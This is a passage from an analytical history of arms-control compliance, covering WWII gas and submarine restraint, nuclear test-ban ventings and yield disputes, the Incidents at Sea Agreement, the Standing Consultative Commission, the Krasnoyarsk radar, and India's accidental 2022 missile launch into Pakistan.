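Fear and military culture may together explain the difference. If Legro is right about the two armies, gas was close to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other holds back. In that case, an accident could do lasting harm only by making one side fear that the other had abandoned restraint, and both sides welcomed a benign explanation. Submarines were closer to a prisoner's dilemma for Germany, because its navy wanted to attack merchant ships whatever Britain did.

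The submarine limit was also lopsided, because it restricted Germany's main weapon against British imports but left Britain free to stop German trade with surface ships. Once those ships had cleared the seas of German merchant ships, Britain had few left to attack in reply. Fearon argues that unequal agreements are harder to enforce, and his argument predicts the German breach without reference to naval culture. By contrast, both sides could have suffered badly in a gas war, and any army could keep the rule by leaving its gas shells in storage.

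### Was gas simply not worth using?

The non-use of gas needs explaining because, according to Legro, governments expected it to be useful. A British review in 1939 concluded that chemical troops would be used more than in the previous war, and after trials that December the British thought gas was potentially a weapon of great value. Ochsner thought that an attacker who chose the time and place would have a marked advantage even over a well-prepared defender.

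But the value of gas depended on the kind of war an army wanted to fight. Many of the reasons against gas in Legro's account of German culture are practical: gas would clog supply lines, its casualties needed intensive care, and it required central control in an army that left decisions to junior commanders. A sensible planner with no attachment to tradition might have rejected gas for the same reasons.

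Germany's later position is a better test, but it doesn't show whether culture or deterrence kept Germany from using gas. Gas slows a fast advance, so it should have become more attractive once Germany was defending itself, but Germany still did not use it. Legro treats this as evidence that old beliefs outlasted the circumstances that had produced them. By then, however, Germany also had more reason to fear a gas war, because Allied bombers could have dropped gas on German cities and Germany had little ability to reply on the same scale.

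### Seven rows and one war

Legro's seven correct predictions out of seven should count as only five. The *Oxley* accident broke no limit between enemies, and the two gas rows describe one shared outcome, since neither Britain nor Germany could have used gas for long without the other replying. If each prediction were an independent coin toss, the chance of getting all five right would be 1 in 32, compared with 1 in 128 for all seven. Legro also knew the outcomes when he made the predictions, which makes their success even weaker evidence.

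Legro defends his choice of cases by noting that they come from one war between the same opponents, so differences in what was at stake cannot explain the results. This controls for a great deal, but it also limits the conclusion to two countries with unusual histories. His fuller study, *Cooperation under Fire* (Legro 1995), also used documents from the United States and the Soviet Union. In *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* (Legro 1996), he described wartime decisions about force as least likely cases for his theory, because most scholars expect outside threats to matter more than beliefs in those decisions. If culture had a strong influence even in war, it should also matter in easier conditions.

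A more serious danger is inferring culture from the outcome. If a historian decides that an army disliked gas because it never used gas, no evidence could disprove the explanation. Legro tries to avoid this by taking his evidence about culture from doctrine, training, exercises, budgets and memoirs, much of it from before the war. That works well for the U-boats and the RAF. It works less well for Britain's restraint with gas, where he admits that the RAF's thinking was more compatible with gas than the army's. He attributes the RAF's restraint to the army's control of gas development and the air force's preference for other bombs. Both points may be true, but if Britain had dropped gas on German cities, the RAF's belief in attacking civilian morale would have explained that just as easily.

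The wider argument was whether culture could replace realism, which explains state behaviour mainly by power and security. Desch (1998), in *Culture Clash*, concluded that cultural theories could usefully supplement realist ones but were unlikely to replace them. He found cultural variables hard to define and measure, and wanted crucial tests, in which rival theories predict different outcomes. Duffield, Farrell and colleagues (1999), in *Isms and Schisms*, disputed this, and Farrell proposed an alternative to relying on crucial tests. Legro's table is an attempt at such a test, but it leaves out deterrence, and the gas cases don't separate the effect of deterrence from that of culture.

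The American navy provides a test that separates culture from strategic interest. Legro writes that the United States neglected the submarine between the wars despite its potential value against Japan, an island country that depended on shipping. He uses this to show that strategic need does not by itself create a submarine culture. But Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the American fleet in the Pacific, told the Nuremberg court that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare there from its first day in the war. The navy adopted the forbidden method without waiting for an accident. The limit had already collapsed in the Atlantic, so the Americans had less to preserve, but Japan's dependence on shipping more easily explains the decision than their navy's traditions do.

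## How did the nuclear test treaties live with repeated breaches?

The Limited Test Ban Treaty survived far more breaches than the wartime limits on bombing and submarines did. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in August 1963. By the end of 1975 the United States had complained to the Soviet Union about 22 explosions that had sent radioactive material across Soviet borders, but neither country had withdrawn or gone back to testing in the open air.

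The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed them underground, as long as no radioactive debris spread outside the testing country's territory. The English text set no minimum amount of debris, so even a trace abroad was a breach. The Russian text was less strict. *The Containment of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Adushkin and Leith, 2001) translates the Russian term for debris as "fallout", which suggests particles settling on the ground rather than any debris in the air. The two governments could therefore agree on what had leaked but disagree about whether the leak broke the treaty.

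### Why underground tests leaked

An underground explosion leaves a cavity full of hot radioactive gas at high pressure, and testers relied on the rock above to hold it in. But the explosion damages that rock, particularly near the surface and along natural faults. Engineers learned mainly from experience that water, clay and carbonate rock make containment harder, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress. They could only estimate conditions underground from samples and models, so no test was certain to stay sealed. They called a fast, massive leak a venting and a small, slow one a seep.

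Most ventings were technical accidents, but the first serious dispute concerned an explosion that was meant to break the surface. On 15 January 1965 the Soviet Union set off a 140-kiloton device 178 metres below a dry river bed in Kazakhstan. The aim was to dig a reservoir, according to *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998). The blast made a crater 408 metres wide, and about 20% of its radioactive products escaped into the atmosphere. The United States and Japan detected the debris over Japan.

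Four days after the test, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced that it had detected venting and that the State Department had asked Moscow for information. It did not accuse the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. The Soviet government replied that the leak was so small that fallout abroad "should be excluded".

On 22 January the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a complaint of his own about an American experiment in which engineers had sped up a nuclear reactor until it burned up. According to the notes in the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, he said both events "may have been accidents". The United States had also taken the Soviet explosion for a weapons test that had vented by accident. Nordyke writes that the two governments closed the matter after several more exchanges, without further explanation.

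The explosion can only loosely be called an accident. The Soviet minister in charge of nuclear weapons had ordered a crater, and a crater explosion always releases some radioactivity. Although he may not have wanted debris to reach Japan, the test is best classed with acts that leaders order while denying that the rule forbids them. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper said at a closed briefing in February that he thought the Soviet Union had deliberately violated the treaty (Warner, 1965, *DCI Briefing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*).

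The United States had a reason to accept the milder reading, because it was also using nuclear explosions to dig craters. It set one off on 14 April 1965, and later that month Dobrynin delivered a complaint about a recent American experiment of this kind.

### Baneberry

On 18 December 1970 the United States had a much clearer accident of its own. Three and a half minutes after Baneberry, an underground test in Nevada, a crack opened in the ground and radioactive gas and dust poured out. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), the crack was 315 feet long, the cloud rose to 8,000 feet, and 86 workers needed decontamination. The Office of Technology Assessment puts the release at 6.7 million curies of radioactivity, about 6% of what the explosion produced.

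Canada detected fresh debris and thought it probably came from Nevada. Keeny (1971), in *Memorandum From the Assistant Director of the Science and Technology Bureau*, told the head of the US arms control agency that the Canadians had raised the matter orally and "in low key", and did not intend to protest formally or treat the event as a violation. Only the Soviet government had officially approached the United States about such debris before. The Soviet Union also complained orally, on 6 January, but did not claim to have detected anything.

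The Atomic Energy Commission stopped testing in Nevada while it investigated. It first hoped to finish by the end of January 1971, then extended the pause until at least 1 March. Investigators were considering two possible causes: unusual geology and a larger explosion than the designers had expected.

Changes in American procedures after Baneberry seem to have worked. Adushkin and Leith count only two later American ventings of more than 1,000 curies, in 1971 and 1980. The Office of Technology Assessment puts all American releases from underground tests between Baneberry and 1988 at about 54,000 curies, less than 1% of what Baneberry released. The deliberate purging of a tunnel in 1986 accounted for two-thirds of those 54,000 curies. Like the apologies in the models described earlier, the pause and the new procedures required a sacrifice, although the United States mainly wanted to protect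 its own workers and public.

### Private complaints and stock replies

By the 1970s the two governments had a routine for Soviet ventings. American monitors collected debris outside the Soviet Union and matched it to particular explosions. A State Department official then called in a Soviet diplomat, usually the minister-counsellor Yuli Vorontsov, and gave him a confidential message. The Americans told the British embassy about these messages as standard practice (U.S. State Department, *Telegram 133038 From the Department of State*, 1975).

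| American message | What it said | Soviet reply |
|---|---|---|
| March 1974 | Regretted debris from two tests in 1973 and asked for information | The authorities were taking the necessary measures |
| January 1975 | Two tests in 1974 were "inconsistent with" the treaty, after 17 earlier cases | Much the same reply |
| June 1975 | The reply was not reassuring enough, and the measures had to succeed | Nothing to add |
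| December 1975 | Expressed deep concern about three more tests | Denied a violation and complained about two American tests |

Nobody had to decide anything quickly. The Americans did not deliver the message in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 57208 From the Department of State* (1974), which concerned explosions in September and October 1973, until 21 March 1974. The Soviet Union replied two months later, and both countries continued testing during this time.

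The American message in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 301860 From the Department of State* (1975) called the latest Soviet explosions "inconsistent with the terms" of the treaty but avoided the word "violation". The Soviet government still denied a violation. Its note, translated in the department's *Telegram 92577 From the Department of State* (1976), said Soviet testers had ruled out any fallout of radioactive "particles" abroad. It then complained that American tests on 3 January and 4 February 1976 had sent radioactive "products" abroad. The Soviet Union was thus applying the treaty's narrow Russian wording to its own tests and something closer to the English wording to American tests.

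The Soviet complaint may have been wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment's list of American releases shows no containment failure between 1971 and 1980. It does include small releases during sampling and drilling after 108 tests, without dating each one, so Soviet monitors could have detected one of those. Either way, the complaint let Moscow present venting as a problem on both sides after the Americans had largely solved theirs.

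The private messages kept relations calm but don't seem to have reduced the leaks. The Americans complained about two Soviet tests from 1973, two from 1974 and three from 1975. In January 1975 they told the Soviet Union that proper precautions could prevent such leaks, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 12344 From the Department of State* (1975). The recorded replies never explained what had gone wrong. The United States accepted a repeated excuse for years, though it complained more firmly each time, whereas players in the experiment by Arechar and colleagues rarely forgave a partner who made the same excuse twice in a row.

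### What secrecy protected

A State Department document that the National Security Archive published in 2013 describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement against publicizing venting incidents". Each government refrained from embarrassing the other, a second form of mutual restraint that kept ventings out of politics and protected both countries' testing from public criticism. The National Security Archive says this mattered more to Washington than to Moscow, probably because American officials had to answer to voters and a free press.

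The secrecy was never complete. The Atomic Energy Commission had announced the Soviet venting in January 1965, and the British prime minister confirmed it in a parliamentary answer the next year (Hansard, 1966). The press widely reported Baneberry's enormous cloud. The agreement mostly hid the smaller cases and the fact that they kept happening.

This harmed the people under the clouds, because both governments classified or withheld evidence that they were giving each other, so residents could not use it to ask for better precautions or medical checks. In April 1966 an American test called Pin Stripe released a radioactive cloud that drifted towards the Midwest. Dairy cows in Nevada had to eat stored feed instead of grass, according to Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 2. August 2013* (2013). The Atomic Energy Commission concluded that there had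 been no health risk, but it also ran the tests.

American tests after Baneberry seem to have posed only a tiny danger to the public. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that someone who stood at the most exposed point on the Nevada site's boundary for every test would have received a thousandth of the dose from a chest X-ray. But it also found that leaving some tests unannounced made people more worried about safety. The dose estimate doesn't cover the larger releases before 1971, or anyone living near the Soviet sites. Adushkin and Leith describe the containment record as poor at one of those sites, the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya.

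Critics of arms control thought the secrecy also did strategic harm. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argued that American tolerance of ventings had taught Soviet leaders that they could break other treaties without penalty. The Soviet government knew from repeated American complaints that the United States was detecting its ventings, but it also knew that the Americans would do nothing more than complain again.

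By 1987 the United States had stopped keeping its accusations private. In March the State Department accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty after debris from a test on 25 February crossed the Soviet border, according to The Press' *Soviet N-test attacked* (1987). Soviet officials later made the same charge about American tests that February and March, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Tests Released Radioactive Isotopes, Soviets Say*, but the Office of Technology Assessment lists no American containment failure that year. The treaty survived these public accusations, as it had the earlier private ones, and both countries kept testing underground.

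### An allowance for mistakes

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. That was ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, but both countries had been testing larger weapons. This time, the negotiators planned for accidents.

A weapon's designers can't predict its yield exactly. Suppose actual yields are normally distributed around the prediction, with a standard deviation of 10%. A country that aims for the treaty limit of 150 kilotons will then exceed it half the time. If it aims for 125 kilotons, it will exceed the limit in about 2% of tests, but it loses part of the range that the treaty allows. Without some tolerance for accidental breaches, each side would have to choose between losing that range and risking a charge of cheating.

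The Soviet Union suggested an understanding about "mistakes" in the spring of 1974. The final version, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' history *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, provides that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year would not be considered a violation". Such a breach would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The United States added that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a wider attempt to get around the treaty.

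This understanding is an accident clause, a term that sets out in advance how the parties will treat unintended breaches. It limits the number of excused breaches, as the tolerance thresholds discussed earlier do, and lets the injured side ask questions without first alleging bad faith. But it doesn't define how many kilotons over the limit count as "slight" or specify how to show that a breach was unintended.

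The clause was at first only an oral agreement, which the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Stoessel, obtained in October 1974. Not everyone who needed to know about it was told. Fred Iklé, who ran the agency responsible for arms control, told the president's national security adviser that he had learned of it only two months earlier (Iklé, 1976, *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*). If he had still been unaware of it after the limit took effect in 1976, he might have called for a response to a slight Soviet breach that his own government had agreed to excuse.

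Iklé thought the understanding was "too loose" and would make compliance hard to monitor. He wanted much tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them. The two governments discussed the clause again that spring, and in July the administration sent the full text to the Senate. This ended the secrecy, but the published text still doesn't define "slight".

### The dispute over Soviet yields

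Neither country ratified the treaty at first, but in 1976 each promised to observe the limit anyway. *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, by Ifft, the former deputy head of the American negotiating team, explains that the two sides were supposed to exchange data on their test sites when they ratified. They therefore began observing the limit without the information they needed to check it.

Suspicions arose almost immediately. In August 1976 the press reported that two Soviet explosions might have exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. Stoessel's *Telegram 12672 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* reports that an American diplomat asked a Soviet official about the explosions at dinner, and the official replied that his government would flatly deny exceeding the limit.

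The Americans estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. They knew how strong a signal a given yield produced in Nevada, but the rock at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan was harder and absorbed less of the blast, so the same explosion produced a stronger signal there. Analysts had to subtract a correction, called the bias, before using the Nevada figures.

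Small errors in the bias have large effects because seismic magnitude is logarithmic. Suppose multiplying the yield by ten adds 0.75 to the magnitude. If analysts set the bias 0.2 too low, they overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85. A test at exactly 150 kilotons would then look like a test at 277 kilotons. The same error would affect every test at the site, so a country that always obeyed the limit could seem to break it repeatedly.

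In 1977 the Carter administration introduced a bias correction that roughly halved its estimates of Soviet yields. The Heritage Foundation suspected that it did so to avoid confronting Moscow. It pointed out that Soviet tests after 1978 looked about twice as large as those of the previous two years. Both sets of tests took place at the same site, so an error in the bias correction could not explain the increase. If the later tests were within 150 kilotons, the earlier ones must have been below 75, and the Heritage Foundation did not believe that the Soviet Union had used only half its allowance for almost three years.

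The comparison is good evidence that yields rose, but it can't show that they passed 150 kilotons. The Soviet Union may have stayed well below the limit at first because it was unsure how the Americans would read its tests, or because it did not yet need larger ones.

The accusations reached the public through leaks to newspaper columnists. Ifft recalls that government scientists could not refute them, because the data were consistent with yields above or below the limit. British seismologists, who allowed more for the difference in rock, produced lower estimates than their American colleagues. Ifft says experts eventually accepted that the British figures were more accurate.

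The US government was divided over whether the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, describes an interagency committee that split three to three in 1987. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think a violation was likely, while the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary's office did. President Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation.

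David Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing that year, says the committee used far too low a bias, and later measurements supported him on the science. He also believes politics influenced the process, because an accusation of cheating eased the pressure to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's proposal for a complete test ban. He had taken one side in the argument, so his account of the other side's motives needs some caution.

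In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure an explosion at its test site. A Soviet team took measurements in Nevada on 17 August, and an American team did so in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and they calculated the yield from the wave's speed. Researchers could then compare the yield directly with the seismic signal, instead of inferring the relationship from tests in Nevada. President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December with new rules for on-site measurements and inspections.

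Joint measurement removed the basis for the accusation, but it did not prove that every earlier Soviet test had stayed within the 150-kiloton limit. Ifft writes that, as far as he is aware, nobody outside Russia knows whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded it, by accident or on purpose. It isn't clear how often the United States exceeded it either.

The yield dispute damaged trust more than the ventings had, even though it may have been largely a false alarm. Debris from a venting was physical evidence of a leak, and the two governments mostly discussed it in private. They argued publicly about yields, and disagreed over whether a breach had even occurred. The allowance for slight breaches helped little, because an estimate of 277 kilotons was too high to be treated as a slight mistake. The Americans needed a better way to measure yields.

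### Why the treaties lasted

A breach of either treaty gave the offender little advantage. Letting radioactive gas drift abroad did not improve a weapon, though it might save the expense of burying the device deeper. Designers learned almost nothing extra from going a few kilotons over the limit. Repeated tests at 300 kilotons could have mattered more, but turning the results into deployed warheads would have taken years. The other side therefore had time for slow diplomacy, and even for an argument about geology that lasted more than a decade.

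Both countries had had ventings, so neither could take a strict line without facing the same charge. That risk restrained the United States less after Baneberry, when the US record improved, but Washington kept raising the Soviet cases in private. By then, both governments' wish to avoid public opposition to testing probably mattered more than their shared guilt.

Each side could also count on detecting a return to open-air testing. This made an unexplained leak easier to tolerate, since it was unlikely to mask a more serious breach. In 1964 and 1965 the United States secretly agreed with Britain to extend its monitoring network to stations in countries such as Pakistan, Mauritius and Australia.

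Most importantly, both governments wanted to keep testing underground. The National Security Archive argues that the 1963 treaty helped them develop weapons by making underground tests routine. Of the 742 Soviet tests that Adushkin and Leith count, 522 took place underground. Churchill had a use for the accident over London in 1940, but ending the treaty over a venting would have gained either superpower little and would have revived the protests against fallout that had led to the treaty.

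Some opponents of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty wanted to exceed its limit of 150 kilotons. The Heritage Foundation argued that the United States needed larger tests to build better warheads, and it cited Soviet cheating as a reason not to ratify the treaty. Accusations of cheating could have become a pretext for such tests, but the Reagan administration kept to the limit even while it accused the Soviet Union of breaking it.

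It is therefore hard to say how much the private complaints and the allowance for mistakes helped the treaties survive. The informal pause in testing that Schelling described also covered underground tests, and the Soviet Union deliberately ended it in 1961. The treaties that lasted required much less. The 1963 treaty also survived the public accusations of 1987, so by then it did not depend on discretion. Discretion may have mattered more in 1965, when the treaty was less than two years old and at least one senator already thought the Soviet Union was cheating.

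## Do hotlines, joint commissions and observers keep a breach from spreading?

When debris from a Soviet nuclear test crossed a border, an American official called in a Soviet diplomat and gave him a private message. For some other kinds of breach, the two governments set up permanent arrangements. They had opened a hotline between their capitals in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, *Mitigating Miscalculation*, 2026).

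A hotline lets one side explain an accident quickly, but that side has to know about the accident and decide to call, and the other side has to believe the explanation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created two bodies that did more than carry messages. One handled dangerous encounters between their navies, and the other handled doubts about compliance with their arms treaties.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

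In the 1960s Soviet and American warships bumped each other, shone lights at each other's bridges and disrupted exercises. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber that had made close passes by the American carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. Alberque and colleagues write that the crash led to negotiations, but the Federation of American Scientists dates the American proposal for talks to March, two months earlier. Moscow accepted in November 1970, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972.

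Under the rules described in Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012), ships watching the other fleet had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Captains could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges, and pilots could not perform aerobatics overhead. Each side also had to publish warnings before doing anything on the high seas that might endanger ships or aircraft.

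A simulated attack can look like a real one until the last moment, so banning simulated attacks reduced how often a captain had to guess whether an attack was real. The ban also made any simulated attack that still occurred more alarming, because a rival obeying the ban would not carry one out. The navies therefore needed a way to explain what had happened. They could complain directly, for example through a naval attaché, and their officers met once a year to review the incidents. Before the first review, in 1973, the head of the American delegation told his officers to take no interest in Soviet secrets and to accept that the Russians could be right (Winkler, 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*).

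Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement, a figure he takes from a retired American admiral. Winkler, a naval historian, also says that incidents fell substantially in the first decade. The fall from a hundred to forty is large, but the figures aren't adjusted for how often the fleets met, and relations between the two governments were also improving. Better evidence comes from the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposing sides without a serious incident between them.

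In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the American ship *Harlan County* was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States claimed that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the rules six times between 11 and 18 April. After two more incidents that month, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly review, planned for 12 May in Moscow. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviet side could then claim that the agreement had been breached and would have to be renegotiated. He added that the review existed to seek redress for violations, so this was the time to use it. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish social programme.

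In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner near Sakhalin Island, and the Soviet Navy tried to interfere with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The American commander in the Pacific summarised the message as "If the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out" and said the harassment then stopped. At the next review, in 1984, the American delegates found their Soviet counterparts very conciliatory.

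Neither episode was an accident, since somebody on the Soviet side evidently meant to harass the Americans. But the agreement gave the Soviet Navy a way to stop without publicly backing down. The Americans made changes too. John Lehman, the secretary of the navy, said in 1983 that his pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets raised the issue at a review.

Soviet admirals also had their own reason to keep the agreement. An American delegate recalled that they valued dealing directly with the US Navy, which set them apart from the other Soviet services. Alberque and colleagues think the agreement has lasted partly because navies run it and are relatively shielded from politics. By their count, only three annual meetings have been missed, in 1994, 2004 and 2014. The US Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records a meeting in Moscow that July, four years after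 Russia annexed Crimea.

The agreement worked less well where the two governments disagreed about the law. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. The United States said its ships had a right to pass through.

Relations between the United States and China show what happens when rivals meet regularly but have no agreed rules. The two countries signed an agreement to consult about safety at sea in January 1998. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for eleven days until the American ambassador negotiated their release. The consultative body held a special meeting about the collision in September, five months later. The two countries disagreed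 about whether the American plane had a right to be there, so neither could hold the other to a shared rule.

Pedrozo, who advised on the 1998 agreement, argues against copying the Soviet model for China. He points out that civilian and law-enforcement vessels carried out most of the Chinese harassment between 2005 and 2009, and a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover them.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

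The Standing Consultative Commission dealt with two agreements that the superpowers signed in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement stopped both sides from building more silos for these missiles. Each country checked the other mainly by satellite, and both agreements banned deliberate concealment.

The Commission met in Geneva, where each country had a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. It had held fifteen sessions by September 1979, when its current and former American commissioners, Robert Buchheim and Sidney Graybeal, testified at a secret hearing. The transcript appears in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

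The Commission's rules kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Graybeal thought this let the two sides discuss an ambiguous event without outsiders immediately concluding that there had been a violation and that the agreements were "coming unglued". Buchheim acknowledged that secrecy conflicted with the American preference for openness. The government therefore told several congressional committees about any understandings the Commission reached, which gave people outside the executive a chance to object.

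Some of the American complaints turned out to be false alarms. In 1973 the United States saw the Soviet Union building extra silos of an unfamiliar design, which would have broken the Interim Agreement if they were for missiles. The Soviet side replied that they were control centres for launching missiles from other silos. American intelligence gradually confirmed this, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977. A dispute can stay open for four years only if the complaining side can safely wait that long. The United States could, because a few dozen additional missiles would not have given the Soviet Union a decisive lead.

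Other problems ended without an admission. The United States suspected that a Soviet air-defence radar had tracked ballistic missiles during tests in 1973 and 1974, possibly to prepare the radar for a forbidden role. The Soviet side denied it, but the activity stopped shortly after the United States complained.

The Soviet Union admitted one breach before the Americans could raise it. By early 1976 it had to dismantle 51 old missile launchers to make up for new ones on submarines, but it missed the deadline for 41 of them. It explained the delay and promised to finish by 1 June. It also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then, and it kept both promises. This is close to contrition in the game-theoretic sense, because the late party accepted a limit on its own forces without retaliating.

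Graybeal considered only one Soviet complaint legitimate, the one about shelters over American missile silos. From 1973, crews modernising Minuteman silos worked under prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. The largest they had used before measured 700 square feet. Between four and twelve silos were covered at any time, each for ten days to four weeks depending on the weather. The Soviets called this deliberate concealment because their satellites couldn't see what was going on underneath. The Americans replied that the shelters only kept out the weather.

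In early 1977 both sides confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification, and the United States reduced the size of its shelters by almost half. The Soviet side said the smaller ones still hindered its satellites. The Americans refused to do more, insisting that they had complied all along. In November 1978 the Soviet Union raised the issue again during negotiations for a new treaty, SALT II, arguing that the shelters made silos for single-warhead missiles harder to tell from silos for missiles with several warheads. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the SALT II text prohibited shelters that impeded verification.

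The Commission therefore only partly resolved the dispute. The United States gave up the shelters when it had a wider agreement to complete. It never had to admit to a violation, and it lost little beyond some protection against the weather.

The Commission's record looks good partly because the people who ran it were describing it while the Carter administration wanted the Senate to approve SALT II. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, the administration conceded that the Soviet Union had repeatedly exploited ambiguities in the treaties. But the Soviet activities had either stopped or turned out to be harmless after more information came in. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) likewise describes most early American complaints as falling into grey areas. The two governments resolved these by writing agreed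 statements about what the ABM Treaty meant.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outwards. A large radar in the interior might guide defensive missiles as well as give warning, and it took years to build. Banning such radars was meant to keep the response window long, by giving each side years of notice if the other decided to defend its whole territory. American officials called this "lead time protection".

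In the late 1970s Soviet planners wanted a radar to cover the approach from the northeast. The treaty allowed sites such as Norilsk, in the far north, but these had terrible weather for construction and no supporting infrastructure. The defence minister and the General Staff instead chose a cheaper site far inland, near Krasnoyarsk, and prepared a cover story that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) bases this account on a book by two former Soviet experts who played key roles in arms talks.

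American intelligence found the radar in July 1983. The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* reports that the American commissioner told his Soviet counterpart in the Commission that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviet side kept to its cover story for years, though its own officials knew it was false. A Soviet reference note from December 1986, which George Washington University has published in translation, states that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inwards.

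The Commission could do little with a violation of this kind. It resolved ambiguities by exchanging information, but here more information would only have proved the Americans right. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, dismissed the Commission as a technical forum for ambiguities and said, "The problem is violations." The Soviet Union had committed the breach to save money, but correcting it meant demolishing a building that the Soviet foreign minister later compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids. The accusation also became public early, so the Soviet Union could not quietly stop, as it had with the air-defence radar. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said Krasnoyarsk had become a matter of "face" for both countries.

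Unresolved complaints then damaged a different agreement. In May 1986 the Reagan administration announced that it would no longer observe the SALT limits on offensive missiles, partly because of Soviet violations such as the Krasnoyarsk radar. The radar was a real violation, but it was also a useful pretext, because some officials had already wanted to drop those limits and Reagan's own missile-defence programme, announced in March 1983, was hard to reconcile with the ABM Treaty.

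The two governments came close to a solution at a review of the ABM Treaty in August 1988. According to White House messages reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov admitted over lunch that the radar was in the wrong place. He offered to restrict its beam and let Americans inspect it, and later suggested running it jointly. He also said a Kremlin faction strongly opposed destroying it, and asked that the United States not "rub its nose in it" if the Soviet Union gave way. The Americans rejected everything short of demolition, because a restricted radar could be converted back and would not restore the lost warning time.

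The review ended without a deal. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the U.S. government said it had been raising the issue of the radar for more than five years, in the Commission and elsewhere. It said it would not conclude any new agreement on strategic weapons while the radar stood, and that it might declare a "material breach", which in international law can entitle the injured party to suspend a treaty.

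The Soviet Union stopped construction that October. In September 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told his American counterpart that the radar was for early warning, and that the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience and cost and would take the radar down. He then told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been "an open violation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports. The Soviet position changed because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a new arms treaty, which the Americans had made conditional on demolition.

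The ABM Treaty survived the dispute and lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defences. The radar was never finished, and a nationwide defence would have needed far more than one radar, so the United States could argue for six years without much danger. The Soviet Union's refusal to admit the violation would have been much more dangerous if the violation had threatened to give it a working defence within months.

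### A missile lands in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia, flew into Pakistan. Pakistan's air force detected it over India at 6:43 p.m., and it came down near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50, according to Newsweek Pakistan's *Foreign Office urges international community to take notice of incident*. The missile was unarmed, and nobody died.

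India and Pakistan had a hotline dating from 1971 and a 2007 agreement on nuclear accidents, yet India said nothing that night or the next day. Pakistan's military spokesman announced the crash on 10 March and asked for an explanation. On 11 March the Indian defence ministry admitted that "a technical malfunction led to the accidental firing of a missile" during routine maintenance. The ministry called the incident "deeply regrettable" and ordered an inquiry, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022).

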